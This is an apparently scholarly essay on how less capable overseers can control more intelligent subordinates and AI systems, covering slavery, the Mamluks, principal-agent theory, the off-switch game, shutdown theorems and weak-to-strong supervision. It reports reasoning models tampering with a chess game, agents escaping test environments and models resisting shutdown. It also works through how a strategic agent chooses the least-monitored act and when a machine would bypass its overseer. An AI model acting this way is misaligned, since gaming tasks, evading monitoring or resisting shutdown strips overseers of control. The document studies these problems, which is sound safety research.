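Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that general-purpose AI models told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it.

Those models were much weaker at chess than Stockfish, so superior skill at the game cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that they had a wider range of actions, because they could affect the computer running the game, whereas an engine can only move pieces. Access alone would not have been enough, because Stockfish would go on playing chess even if it had permission to change any file on its computer. Its search considers only legal moves. The models also had the general intelligence needed to recognise that the game was a program, and that changing the program was a way to get the result they had been told to get.

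The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the range of actions, because the models also differ from engines in their training and in how people give them goals. A model told in words to win has to infer that it should win by playing, a condition an engine's owner never has to add. The models also did not resist anyone who tried to stop them. Still, the result suggests that the same intelligence can be harmless or troublesome depending on what it can act on. A model that could only submit legal moves might have played badly, but it could not have tampered with anything.

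Restricting a system's actions in this way works however intelligent the system is, as long as the restriction holds. It takes little away from a chess engine's usefulness, because the engine needs only legal moves to do its job. It would take away far more from an AI agent that a company buys to deal with its customers or repair its software, because the agent is useful largely for taking steps that nobody listed in advance.

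## Slaves, soldiers and experts as subordinates

Until recently, anyone who wanted to delegate work that required judgment had to give it to another person. Masters, kings and employers therefore faced the problem that AI agents now raise, of controlling subordinates who are useful because they can decide things for themselves. Unlike a chess engine, a human subordinate knows that he has an overseer, can act outside his assigned task, and may want things the overseer would refuse him. Many subordinates have also been as intelligent as the people they served, and some have been more intelligent. We can therefore look among them for cases where less intelligent people controlled more intelligent ones, as Hinton's question invites us to do.

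### The living tool

Aristotle called slaves living tools, which an owner needs to use the lifeless ones. In a passage that Winner quotes, he could imagine masters not needing slaves only if each tool did its own work "at the word of command or by intelligent anticipation", as if a weaver's shuttle wove by itself.

Winner observes that modern writing about automation still relies on this picture. People think about technology almost entirely in terms of the master's one-way power over the slave, and rarely use other political ideas such as membership or consent. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning compulsory labour, and entered English through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers overthrow their human owners.

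Aristotle's phrase covers two different abilities. A tool that works at the word of command only has to recognise the command, but one that anticipates has to work out what its owner wants, and so predict the owner. A slave who knows that his master inspects the cloth every morning can have it ready, but he also knows that nobody will look at it in the afternoon. This is the difficulty behind Wiener's remark about clever slaves.

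Winner also recalls Hegel's account of a master who comes to depend on his slave, while the slave gains a sense of himself by working on the material world. Winner thinks people's relation to technology is closer to this than to Čapek's revolution. The Skolt herders' dependence on their snowmobiles fits that view, since it led them to lose control without any rebellion.

### Slavery as an answer to Hinton

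*'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), a pair of letters to the *Guardian*, offered counterexamples to Hinton. Rachel Withers gave the example of coronaviruses, which regulate human behaviour without any intelligence. But a virus has no goals, so it can disrupt people's control without being in control itself. George Burt gave better examples, slavery and political oppression, and argued that differences in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed are irrelevant to how well these institutions work.

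Burt's examples show that intelligence is not enough to make a person free, since many enslaved people must have been cleverer than their owners. But they do not show that a less intelligent group can control a more intelligent one, because the enslaved and their owners did not differ in intelligence as groups. Slaveholders had other advantages, namely the weapons, courts that enforced their claims, and usually greater numbers. In 1860, about four million of the twelve million people in the slave states of the US were enslaved.

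Control was less secure where subordinates outnumbered the people controlling them. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue outnumbered everyone else by about seven to one, and the revolt they began in 1791 led to the independence of Haiti. But numbers alone did not decide the outcome, since Jamaica had a similar imbalance and British forces put down the revolts there.

Slaveholders themselves thought intelligence mattered to control. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Frederick Douglass, who became a leading campaigner against slavery, recalled that his master in Baltimore stopped his own wife from teaching Douglass, saying that learning would make him unmanageable. In 1838 Douglass escaped by train, dressed as a sailor and carrying a free seaman's papers, which described a man who looked little like him. He boarded as the train was leaving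 to avoid buying a ticket at the station, where a clerk would have had time to examine the papers. The busy conductor only glanced at them.

Slaveholders kept control partly by limiting what the people they enslaved could learn. AI developers can hardly copy that method, because they make their systems useful by training them on a large part of what people have written.

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) warns that equating AI with oppressed people risks trivialising the achievement of human rights, and overlooks the difference between feeling and simulating feeling. The comparison is useful only for understanding the means of control, and Douglass's master had no right to use any of them. Chesterman also mentions the *peculium* of Roman law, property that a master let a slave manage. A slave had no legal personality, but with a *peculium* he could act as more than an agent,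 and one who traded well might eventually buy his freedom. Roman masters who wanted initiative from their slaves evidently found that fear was not enough.

### The price of disobedience

Economists study such relationships under the name of principal-agent theory. A principal gives a task to an agent, who has interests of his own and knows things that the principal does not. In a simple version, an agent who weighs only costs and benefits will obey if:

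chance of detection × penalty > gain from disobeying

Suppose an agent would gain 10 by disobeying but face a penalty of 100 if caught. He will obey if the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent. A principal who cannot watch him more closely can raise the penalty to 200, and then any chance above 5 per cent is enough. Employers sometimes do this by paying well, because a well-paid worker loses more if dismissed.

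The inequality has no term for intelligence, which helps explain how a dull master backed by the law could control a brilliant slave. Intelligence still matters because a smarter agent can choose acts with a lower chance of detection.

Suppose there are twenty ways to disobey. The principal detects them 50 per cent of the time on average, but one of them only 2 per cent of the time. If an honest but careless agent makes errors at random, the principal catches half of them and misses three in a row only one time in eight. A strategic agent chooses the act with the 2 per cent chance of detection. If the penalty is 100 and the gain is 10, his expected penalty is only 2, so he is better off disobeying. He could do it 34 times and still have an even chance of never being caught. To deter him by punishment alone, the principal would have to raise the penalty above 500.

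The average of 50 per cent is accurate, but the principal cannot see this problem from it. The principal makes enough effort but distributes it badly, since a check of just over 10 per cent on every act would deter the agent from all twenty. Moving some effort to the neglected act would solve the problem, but the principal has to know about all twenty acts to do that. If the agent thinks of a twenty-first, there may be no check on it at all. Unannounced inspections also help, because an agent who cannot tell where the principal will look cannot pick the safest act.

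### Nature and opponents that plot

Wiener described the same difference in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, using two devils from religious history. He compared nature, the scientist's opponent, to Saint Augustine's devil, which is hard to understand but does not change its methods once somebody has understood them. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so it bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and changes that policy when it sees the other side starting to work it out. Wiener thought scientists were poorly prepared for this second kind of opponent, because a physicist can make mistakes for months and still succeed through one good idea, whereas a chess player's opponent is ready to exploit a single bad move.

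Engineers make a similar distinction between safety engineering, which protects against accidents, and security engineering, which protects against people who intend harm. In 1995 the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham compared the two tasks to programming Murphy's computer, on which anything that can go wrong will, and Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

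The X-29's three computers show why a design that protects against accidents may not protect against sabotage. If each computer fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in a million. That is excellent protection against accidents, but a saboteur would damage two computers together, so the calculation can't be used to estimate his chances. Security engineers have to ask how hard the easiest attack would be instead of estimating how often a failure will occur, as safety engineers can.

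An intelligent subordinate is not necessarily an opponent. Most employees never look for the act with the 2 per cent chance of detection, and an employer who treats them all as thieves will waste money and goodwill. But if a subordinate may want something the overseer would forbid, evidence about random errors does not show how he would behave when he could choose when to act.

### The Mamluks

The inequality assumes that the principal can impose the penalty. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) suggests that rulers killed by their own guards may resemble many AI catastrophe scenarios more closely than the usual economic examples do. The Mamluks of Egypt are a particularly clear example of such guards.

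Mamluks were slave soldiers. Dealers bought them as boys, many of them Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and sold them to Muslim rulers. Their masters converted them to Islam, trained them for years in riding and archery, and usually freed them when they finished training and joined the master's household troops. Because they were foreigners with no local family, a ruler could hope they would be loyal only to him.

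Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt from 1240, had good evidence for that hope. Other troops had deserted him during an earlier struggle for power, but his Mamluks had stayed. As sultan he bought many more and stationed his main regiment on an island in the Nile. He died in November 1249, while Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. The following February, his Mamluks played a leading part in defeating the French at Mansura.

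His son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving his own followers the positions his father's men expected to keep. On 2 May 1250, a group of Mamluks killed him. Al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, reigned briefly before a Mamluk commander named Aybak became sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

We have no reason to think that the Mamluks were more intelligent than the dynasty they replaced. They succeeded because they were the best armed force in the country and had trained and lived together for years, so they could act together. Al-Salih had deliberately given them both advantages, because a weak or divided regiment would have been no use against the French. A sultan could not keep weapons away from the Mamluks, as a plantation owner could from the people he enslaved, and still have an army.

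The slave soldiers' loyalty to al-Salih was probably genuine, but it did not carry over to an heir who threatened their positions, and al-Salih could not have tested that while he was alive. The new rulers knew the danger well, but they kept buying slave soldiers because they needed them against the Mongols and the crusaders. Baybars, whom chroniclers name among Turanshah's killers, helped kill Sultan Qutuz in 1260 and took his place.

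### A staff cleverer than its boss

LeCun uses a much more peaceful comparison. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he predicts that everyone will be "the boss of a staff of super smart virtual people", who will do what we ask better than we could ourselves. He says we should feel no more threatened than a manager whose team includes more intelligent people, and that he has plenty of experience as that manager. He has also pointed out that political leaders often have cleverer staff, few of whom want the leader's job.

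Hiring an expert such as a lawyer works, though not perfectly. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared nearly 100,000 house sales in the Chicago area and found that estate agents' own homes stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer, and sold for 3.7 per cent more, than comparable homes they sold for clients. An agent who keeps 1.5 per cent of the price gains only $150 by holding out for another $10,000, and so has a reason to persuade the client to accept an early offer. The client rarely knows enough to object, but still sells the house, for a few per cent less than it might have fetched.

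Several things keep such losses small. An estate agent knows more than the client about house prices, but not about everything. The client can ask a second agent, who competes with the first and has no reason to protect him. A court will punish outright fraud, and the agent has a licence and a reputation to lose. LeCun's comparison leaves out these safeguards. It is also less reassuring when the staff surpass their boss in every field, including checking on other staff.

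Managers also rely on their employees to follow unstated rules. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the AI agents which had broken out of test environments that year were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed the leaky design of the environments. An accountant who broke into another company's files to finish a report could hardly use that defence, because any accountant knows not to do this without being told. If AI agents have to be contained to prevent what human staff avoid through common sense, they are less like LeCun's staff than he suggests.

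In Seoul the same month, LeCun gave a different reason for calm. He said present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, 박 (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. That may be true, but it makes safety depend on a lack of intelligence. LeCun expects machines to match people in every field, and once they do, only his claim about their motives would still support his case.

### Hanson's young king

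In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that clever subordinates pose no special danger. He is responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described people gradually losing control to AI systems that pursue measurable targets and, in some cases, influence for themselves. Hanson reads this as a prediction about agency rents, the extra rewards that agents can earn because others cannot see everything they know and do. He argues that Christiano is right only if these rents grow so large that people end up worse off than with no AI at all.

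According to Hanson, the very large literature on principals and agents "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". It does identify many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Most models assume perfectly rational agents and still typically predict modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and suspects that the child would do better with more capable ones.

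Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, took up the example in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Edward V of England lost his throne to his own protector, the future Richard III, who probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal. A reader objected that a list of deposed children proves little, since advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. If a gap in wisdom matters, children should have lost their thrones more often than adults, but neither Armstrong nor the reader gave figures on that.

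Carlier and Davidson concluded that the principal-agent literature could contribute little to either side of the dispute. After an extensive search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume both sides are perfectly rational, so they cannot show the effect of a gap in reasoning ability. Nearly all also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out actions the principal has not foreseen, and that a court will enforce the contract. Hanson replied that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

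Hanson is right that the literature does not support the pessimists, but it offers little reassurance about a case it has almost never examined. Holding "all else equal" also leaves out trouble that intelligence could cause by changing other things. A more intelligent agent may be better at hiding its actions, harder to replace and better at coordinating with others, all of which are on Hanson's own list of things that make agency harder. Copies of one AI model might coordinate particularly easily.

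Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect unusually high agency rents. He expects AI systems to gain influence from ordinary rents, and he worries about what they might later do with it. Principal-agent theory does not cover that later use. Carlier and Davidson note that if an agent spends honest wages on a gun and shoots the principal, the theory does not count the murder as an agency rent. Al-Salih's Mamluk regiment would similarly have appeared to provide excellent service at a reasonable cost in 1249.

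Some researchers apply principal-agent theory to AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, regards the theory and the law of agency as a robust framework for many of the problems these agents raise. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined, under other names, several forms of AI scheming, including "deferred subversion", in which an agent waits for a better opportunity. These are good reasons to borrow the theory's concepts, but its estimates of the size of losses come from human cases and are much harder to transfer to AI.

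### The rough equality of minds

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal minds. Nobody stated the assumption because it had never failed. Rost's test case is a superintelligent system to which people delegate limited authority while keeping the legal right to suspend or replace it.

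Delegation to human experts, such as central bankers, relies on three checks. The bank publishes its reasoning, its officials answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. If one check is weak, the others can make up for it. For example, if a bank's reasoning is obscure, its officials still have to answer to a committee with economists on its staff. Rost argues that a radical gap in ability would weaken all three checks together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the work for themselves. The X-29 aircraft had analogue backups to guard against the same kind of shared failure.

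Rost distinguishes two reasons why overseers might not understand a system. Sometimes they lack access, as with a sentencing program used in Wisconsin whose maker kept its workings secret. Better tools or a court order could in principle fix that. In other cases the reasoning might be beyond human minds even if every step were visible. Rost thinks this would probably be true of a system valued for thinking in ways people cannot.

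The argument is persuasive about explanations but less so about removal. A parliament can dismiss a central banker because prices have doubled, without understanding why, and airline passengers did not need to understand MCAS to want the 737 MAX grounded. Rost accepts that sanctions are the most manageable of the three checks, but doubts that they would work against a system able to get around them. He also suggests limiting such a system to fields where people can judge the results. Part of his conclusion follows from his definition, since he calls a gap radical once it disables the checks that work on human institutions. One cannot tell from the definition how large such a gap would be.

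The human cases all fall on the near side of that point, and masters had the further advantage of sharing a human nature with their subordinates. An owner knew without research that the people he enslaved feared pain and loved their children, and he used both against them. An employer can guess what a bonus is worth to an accountant. The penalty in the inequality deters only a subordinate who minds it, and nobody can assume that an AI system minds dismissal, prison or disgrace. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power might replace wages in a model, but that works only for a system that wants computing power.

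Developers also have advantages that no master had. They can run the same model through thousands of tests, inspect its internal workings to some extent, and retrain it. Above all, they can try to shape its goals. If training reduced the gain from disobeying to zero, even a small chance of detection would be enough to deter it, and the gap in intelligence would matter much less. LeCun hopes to achieve this by design. The history of slaves and soldiers is no evidence against it, because masters could change little of what their subordinates wanted. But it is hard to confirm that such training has worked. Al-Salih chose his soldiers young, supervised their upbringing and saw them stay when others deserted, yet he still could not find out how they would treat his son.

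## The off-switch game

Human subordinates resist their masters because they want things for themselves, such as freedom, better pay or a sultan's throne. Nobody has to build such wants into an AI system, but by Hinton's argument about sub-goals, any system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

### Staying switched on as a means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized it in 2012 as "instrumental convergence". Bostrom claimed that a few intermediate aims, including self-preservation, would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do "if it's dead".

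In 2019 Russell and LeCun argued about this in a Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. LeCun had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Russell replied with a small mathematical model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person nearby may switch it off, and the robot can reach a button that would disable the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, so its best plan includes pressing the button.

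The robot in this model has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct, so LeCun's point about horns does not address Russell's argument, just as his point about orangutans did not address Hinton's.

LeCun's replies about design were better. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He said nobody competent would give a powerful machine a goal without safeguards, or leave out a way to add new ones, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. In Russell's model, the robot would leave the button alone if the penalty for harming a person were worth more than 1 per cent of a coffee. LeCun also thought that a second machine, built only to stop the first, would win every time because specialised machines beat general ones. That is true of chess, which has fixed rules, but stopping a system that might try anything is not a narrow task.

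Russell answered that people do leave important things out of the goals they give machines, and pointed to Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had spent years maximising clicks. LeCun had mentioned the same episode as evidence that people notice and correct such mistakes. Both were right about it, but Facebook's software did not understand the correction and could not have opposed it. A system that pursued its current objective, and understood that its developers were about to replace that objective, would have a reason to stop them. LeCun's remedy of updating the objective is therefore least dependable in the kind of system that worried Russell.

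Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem but Russell would not. The later *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun* says that the thread probably didn't change many minds and that "confusion hangs thick in the air".

### Where the argument can fail

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflated. The first is that self-preservation or power would help an agent reach its goals, and the second is that the agent will pursue them. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that the system would accept disaster for humanity to reach its goal. Thorstad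 is right that nobody has established this merely by showing that power is useful. Even so, such a system has some reason to stay switched on, and something else in its goals has to outweigh that reason if it is to accept being switched off.

Some systems, including chess engines, lack even that reason. A system whose only goal is to answer one question gains nothing by running after it has answered. If a system's goals change from one conversation to the next, it has no lasting goal that would give it a reason to protect its future.

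Correction can also mean changing a system's goals while leaving it switched on. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general reason to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This argument is more convincing for an agent that changes its own mind than for one deciding whether to let its developers retrain it. The second agent still has its old goal while it decides, and retraining would make that goal harder to achieve.

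### A machine with a reason to ask

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to give a machine a reason to leave its off-switch alone. Their model has one human and one machine. The machine's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but the machine is not certain what that is.

1. The machine has an action in mind. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off.
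2. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.
3. If the action goes ahead, both receive its value to the human. Otherwise both receive 0.

A human who never makes mistakes will allow good actions and stop bad ones. If she switches the machine off, the action must have been bad for her, so stopping it does not set back the machine's objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a human, the machine never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. This incentive to wait does not depend on the threat of a penalty.

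The human's decision has to depend on whether the action is good. A switch that went off at random would give the machine no information about the action, so the machine would do better to avoid it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and -20 with probability 0.1, and she errs with probability e, by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one.

- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 20 = 7
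- waiting: 0.9 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 - 11e

Waiting is better if 9 - 11e is more than 7, that is, if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The table shows how the average value of waiting falls as the human makes more mistakes.

| Machine's choice | Average value to the human |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 7 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 9 |
| Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time | 7.9 |
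| Wait for a human who errs 25% of the time | 6.25 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |

Now suppose the machine is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 - 10.1e, so the limit on e falls to about 2 per cent. A human who errs one time in ten could stop the first machine, but the second would bypass her because it has less to learn from asking, even though both machines have the same goal.

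If the machine's confidence is justified, bypassing the overseer is better for her, on average, than waiting. Acting is worth 9.7, while waiting for someone who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth about 8.9. But if the machine is overconfident and the true probability is still 0.9, it will act at once and produce an average of 7, when waiting would have produced 7.9. An overseer who sees only that the machine has bypassed her cannot tell whether its confidence was justified.

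Confidence does not settle the matter alone, because the stakes also count. If G is the chance that the action is good times what it would gain, and B is the chance that it is bad times what it would cost, and acting at once is better than switching off, the machine waits when:

e < B / (B + G)

If the possible loss rises from 20 to 900 and the machine is still 99 per cent confident, B is 9 and G is 9.9, so the machine will wait even for a human who errs 47 per cent of the time. A well-informed machine could therefore still defer on the decisions that matter most, if it recognises how bad the worst outcome would be.

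### Human error and the price of asking

The error rate in the example is fixed, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. They also let the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, with average μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the machine's next best choice, is then:

σ² × r - |μ| × c

Here r measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine is more likely to defer when it is unsure and she is discerning, and less likely when it expects a large benefit that she may block. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the machine's choice always depends on just five statistics.

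*The Off-Switch Game* includes the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch, because the car can judge quite well what it should do and a toddler could not recognise a fault or respond sensibly to one. The example is worrying for anyone who expects machines to become far more capable than adults, because the paper's model does not treat adults as a special case. An adult would be in the toddler's position if the machine became much better than her at judging actions.

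Designers might try to prevent this by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the added uncertainty makes the machine less useful, because it can no longer identify which actions to propose, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. The machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and better evidence will reduce that uncertainty.

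Asking is also worthwhile only if it adds more value than is lost to delay and attention. In the example, asking even a perfect human adds only 2 to the value of acting for the less confident machine, and only 0.2 for the more confident one. If each question loses 0.5 to delay and attention, the more confident machine should not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine with another way to find out what people want might disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

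Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it cannot be certain that the human's response will reveal what she really wants. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work by the Berkeley group, which found that a machine can serve an imperfect human better by sometimes disobeying her literal instructions and acting on her underlying preferences instead.

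### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* but keep the shared goal and the perfectly rational human. They find that the best joint strategy can still have the machine bypass the human.

In the main example, a human wants a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works with only one version, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

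| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5, the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | -1, nothing happens | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she faces an even chance of +3 or -5 on version 1.0, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of -1 or +5, so she agrees. The pair's average payoff over all four cases is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs the older code without asking, which risks only a harmless failure, and asks about the newer code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0.

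If the human knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always safely defer to her, and if the machine knows everything she knows, it never needs to. When each side has private knowledge, Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the machine asks about both types of code when she can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the machine to ask about one type and run the other without asking. She can then infer from being asked which type it has and, because she knows the full version number, block the one combination that crashes the computer.

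If the machine could tell the human everything it had observed, it could leave every decision to her. Limited communication does not reliably help, because adding one more possible message sometimes makes the machine defer less. Rost's point about reasoning beyond human minds applies here, since she might not understand the machine's reasons even if it could send them in full.

All these strategies by definition maximize the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that they can still be a concern because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. For example, she might want to keep the final decision even if some files are deleted as a result.

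### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers the possibility that developers will fail to give a machine the human's own goals. He asks how they could still build an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

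The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. If the agent prefers to stay on, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers to be off, it will try to cause one. The proof relies on modest conditions, such as that the agent looks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of the outcome it favors. The agent must also be indifferent to whether it tampers with the button, apart from the effects.

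An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It might discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose it is exactly indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three. Because it prefers four facts to three, it must prefer a long life with four to a short life with three. If its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

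The third theorem is about patience. A useful agent should be willing to discover no facts now and 101 at the next step, rather than 50 now and none later. If we also assume that it values a final step with no facts the same as shutting down before that step, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. Greater patience makes an agent more useful, but also willing to give up more to keep its shutdown button from being pressed.

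Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts they could confirm that the dislike was general enough. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still mislead the person about to press it, build a decoy, or persuade another system to interfere. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

### Leaving some preferences incomplete

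The second and third theorems require complete preferences, so Thornley proposes to train agents that lack them. Someone choosing between a job in Paris and a job in Rome may have no preference, and may still have none if the Rome job paid another 100 euros a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer Rome. An agent that lacked a preference between long and short lives in this way would still lack one if the long life contained more facts, so it would have no reason to give anything up to change the length of its life. Between lives of the same length, it would still prefer the one with more facts.

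Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested the idea on small agents that collect coins on a grid and can reach a button that lengthens the game. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently for each game length, and for making each available length equally likely. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that training agents in the new way makes them less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more moves and brings a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent usually presses it. An agent trained in the new way presses it half the time, and would do so even if the extra moves were worth a thousand coins. A delivery robot with such preferences might have no reason to recharge its battery.

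The loss is serious, but it is hard to separate from the benefit, because an agent that would keep itself running longer to gain a thousand coins has a reason to interfere with its off-switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches by treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine learns what a human wants. One of its conditions is that preferences about shutdown are independent of all other preferences.

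Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's first theorem describes the situation that matters, because it concerns an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares at all about people's wishes would take an urgent request to shut down into account, since the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous.

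This reply works well for agents that care about people's wishes and know less than the people making the request, as a dog knows less than its owner about what is safe to eat. In the off-switch game, a machine that believes it knows better gives less weight to a request, so the reply is weakest when the machine knows far more than its overseer. The example of the 900-point loss is somewhat reassuring, because a machine that took the possibility of catastrophe seriously would keep deferring even to quite unreliable people.

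### How well trained systems fit the models

The off-switch game assumes that the machine aims at what is good for the human and is uncertain only about what that is. Training does not guarantee that a machine will have this aim. Thorstad mentions an agent that developers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which reduced the number to zero. An agent with an aim like that gains nothing from an overseer's opinion about tomatoes, so uncertainty about her preferences gives it no reason to defer to her.

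Researchers disagree about how far training misses its target. The AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that agents would very probably avoid shutdown in some new situations if training left them equally likely to learn any goal consistent with their past rewards. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible for current models because they learn general concepts. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. He adds that some models in a 2025 experiment kept working after a shutdown notice, but clearer instructions largely or wholly stopped this.

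In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because each carried out what it had learned without regard to its objective. AI agents now work out new steps towards a goal as they go, which brings them closer to the systems Russell described. They still do not fit the off-switch models neatly. A developer cannot set a language model's uncertainty about human wishes to a chosen level, and the model may not have one consistent set of preferences for a theorem to describe. Its interactions also run over many rounds, whereas the games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Garber and colleagues each last one round.

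Despite these gaps, the models show how a difference in intelligence could weaken control even if the machine is not hostile and does not want power. Making an aircraft stronger gives it no reason to resist its pilot, but a machine that judges its own actions better than its overseer does has less reason to accept correction, even if it aims to serve her interests. How much less depends on e, the overseer's error rate, which is likely to rise as the machine's work becomes harder for people to check.

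## Weaker judges overseeing stronger models

Because AI models come in many sizes, researchers can measure how an overseer's error rate changes as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They use a small model in place of the human overseer and a larger one in place of the system that people would struggle to judge, and they count the overseer's mistakes by checking its judgments against known answers. The general problem, which they call scalable oversight, is how to supervise a system that may be better than its supervisor at most of the skills a task requires.

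### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest.

1. They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a strong model on those labels.
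3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the difference between the two models the weak labels had recovered:

gap recovered = (student - supervisor) / (ceiling - supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent on a task. The strong model scores 70 per cent when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80 per cent when trained on correct answers. Training on the weak labels has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 80 per cent. A strong model that merely copied its supervisor would score 60 per cent and recover none of the gap.

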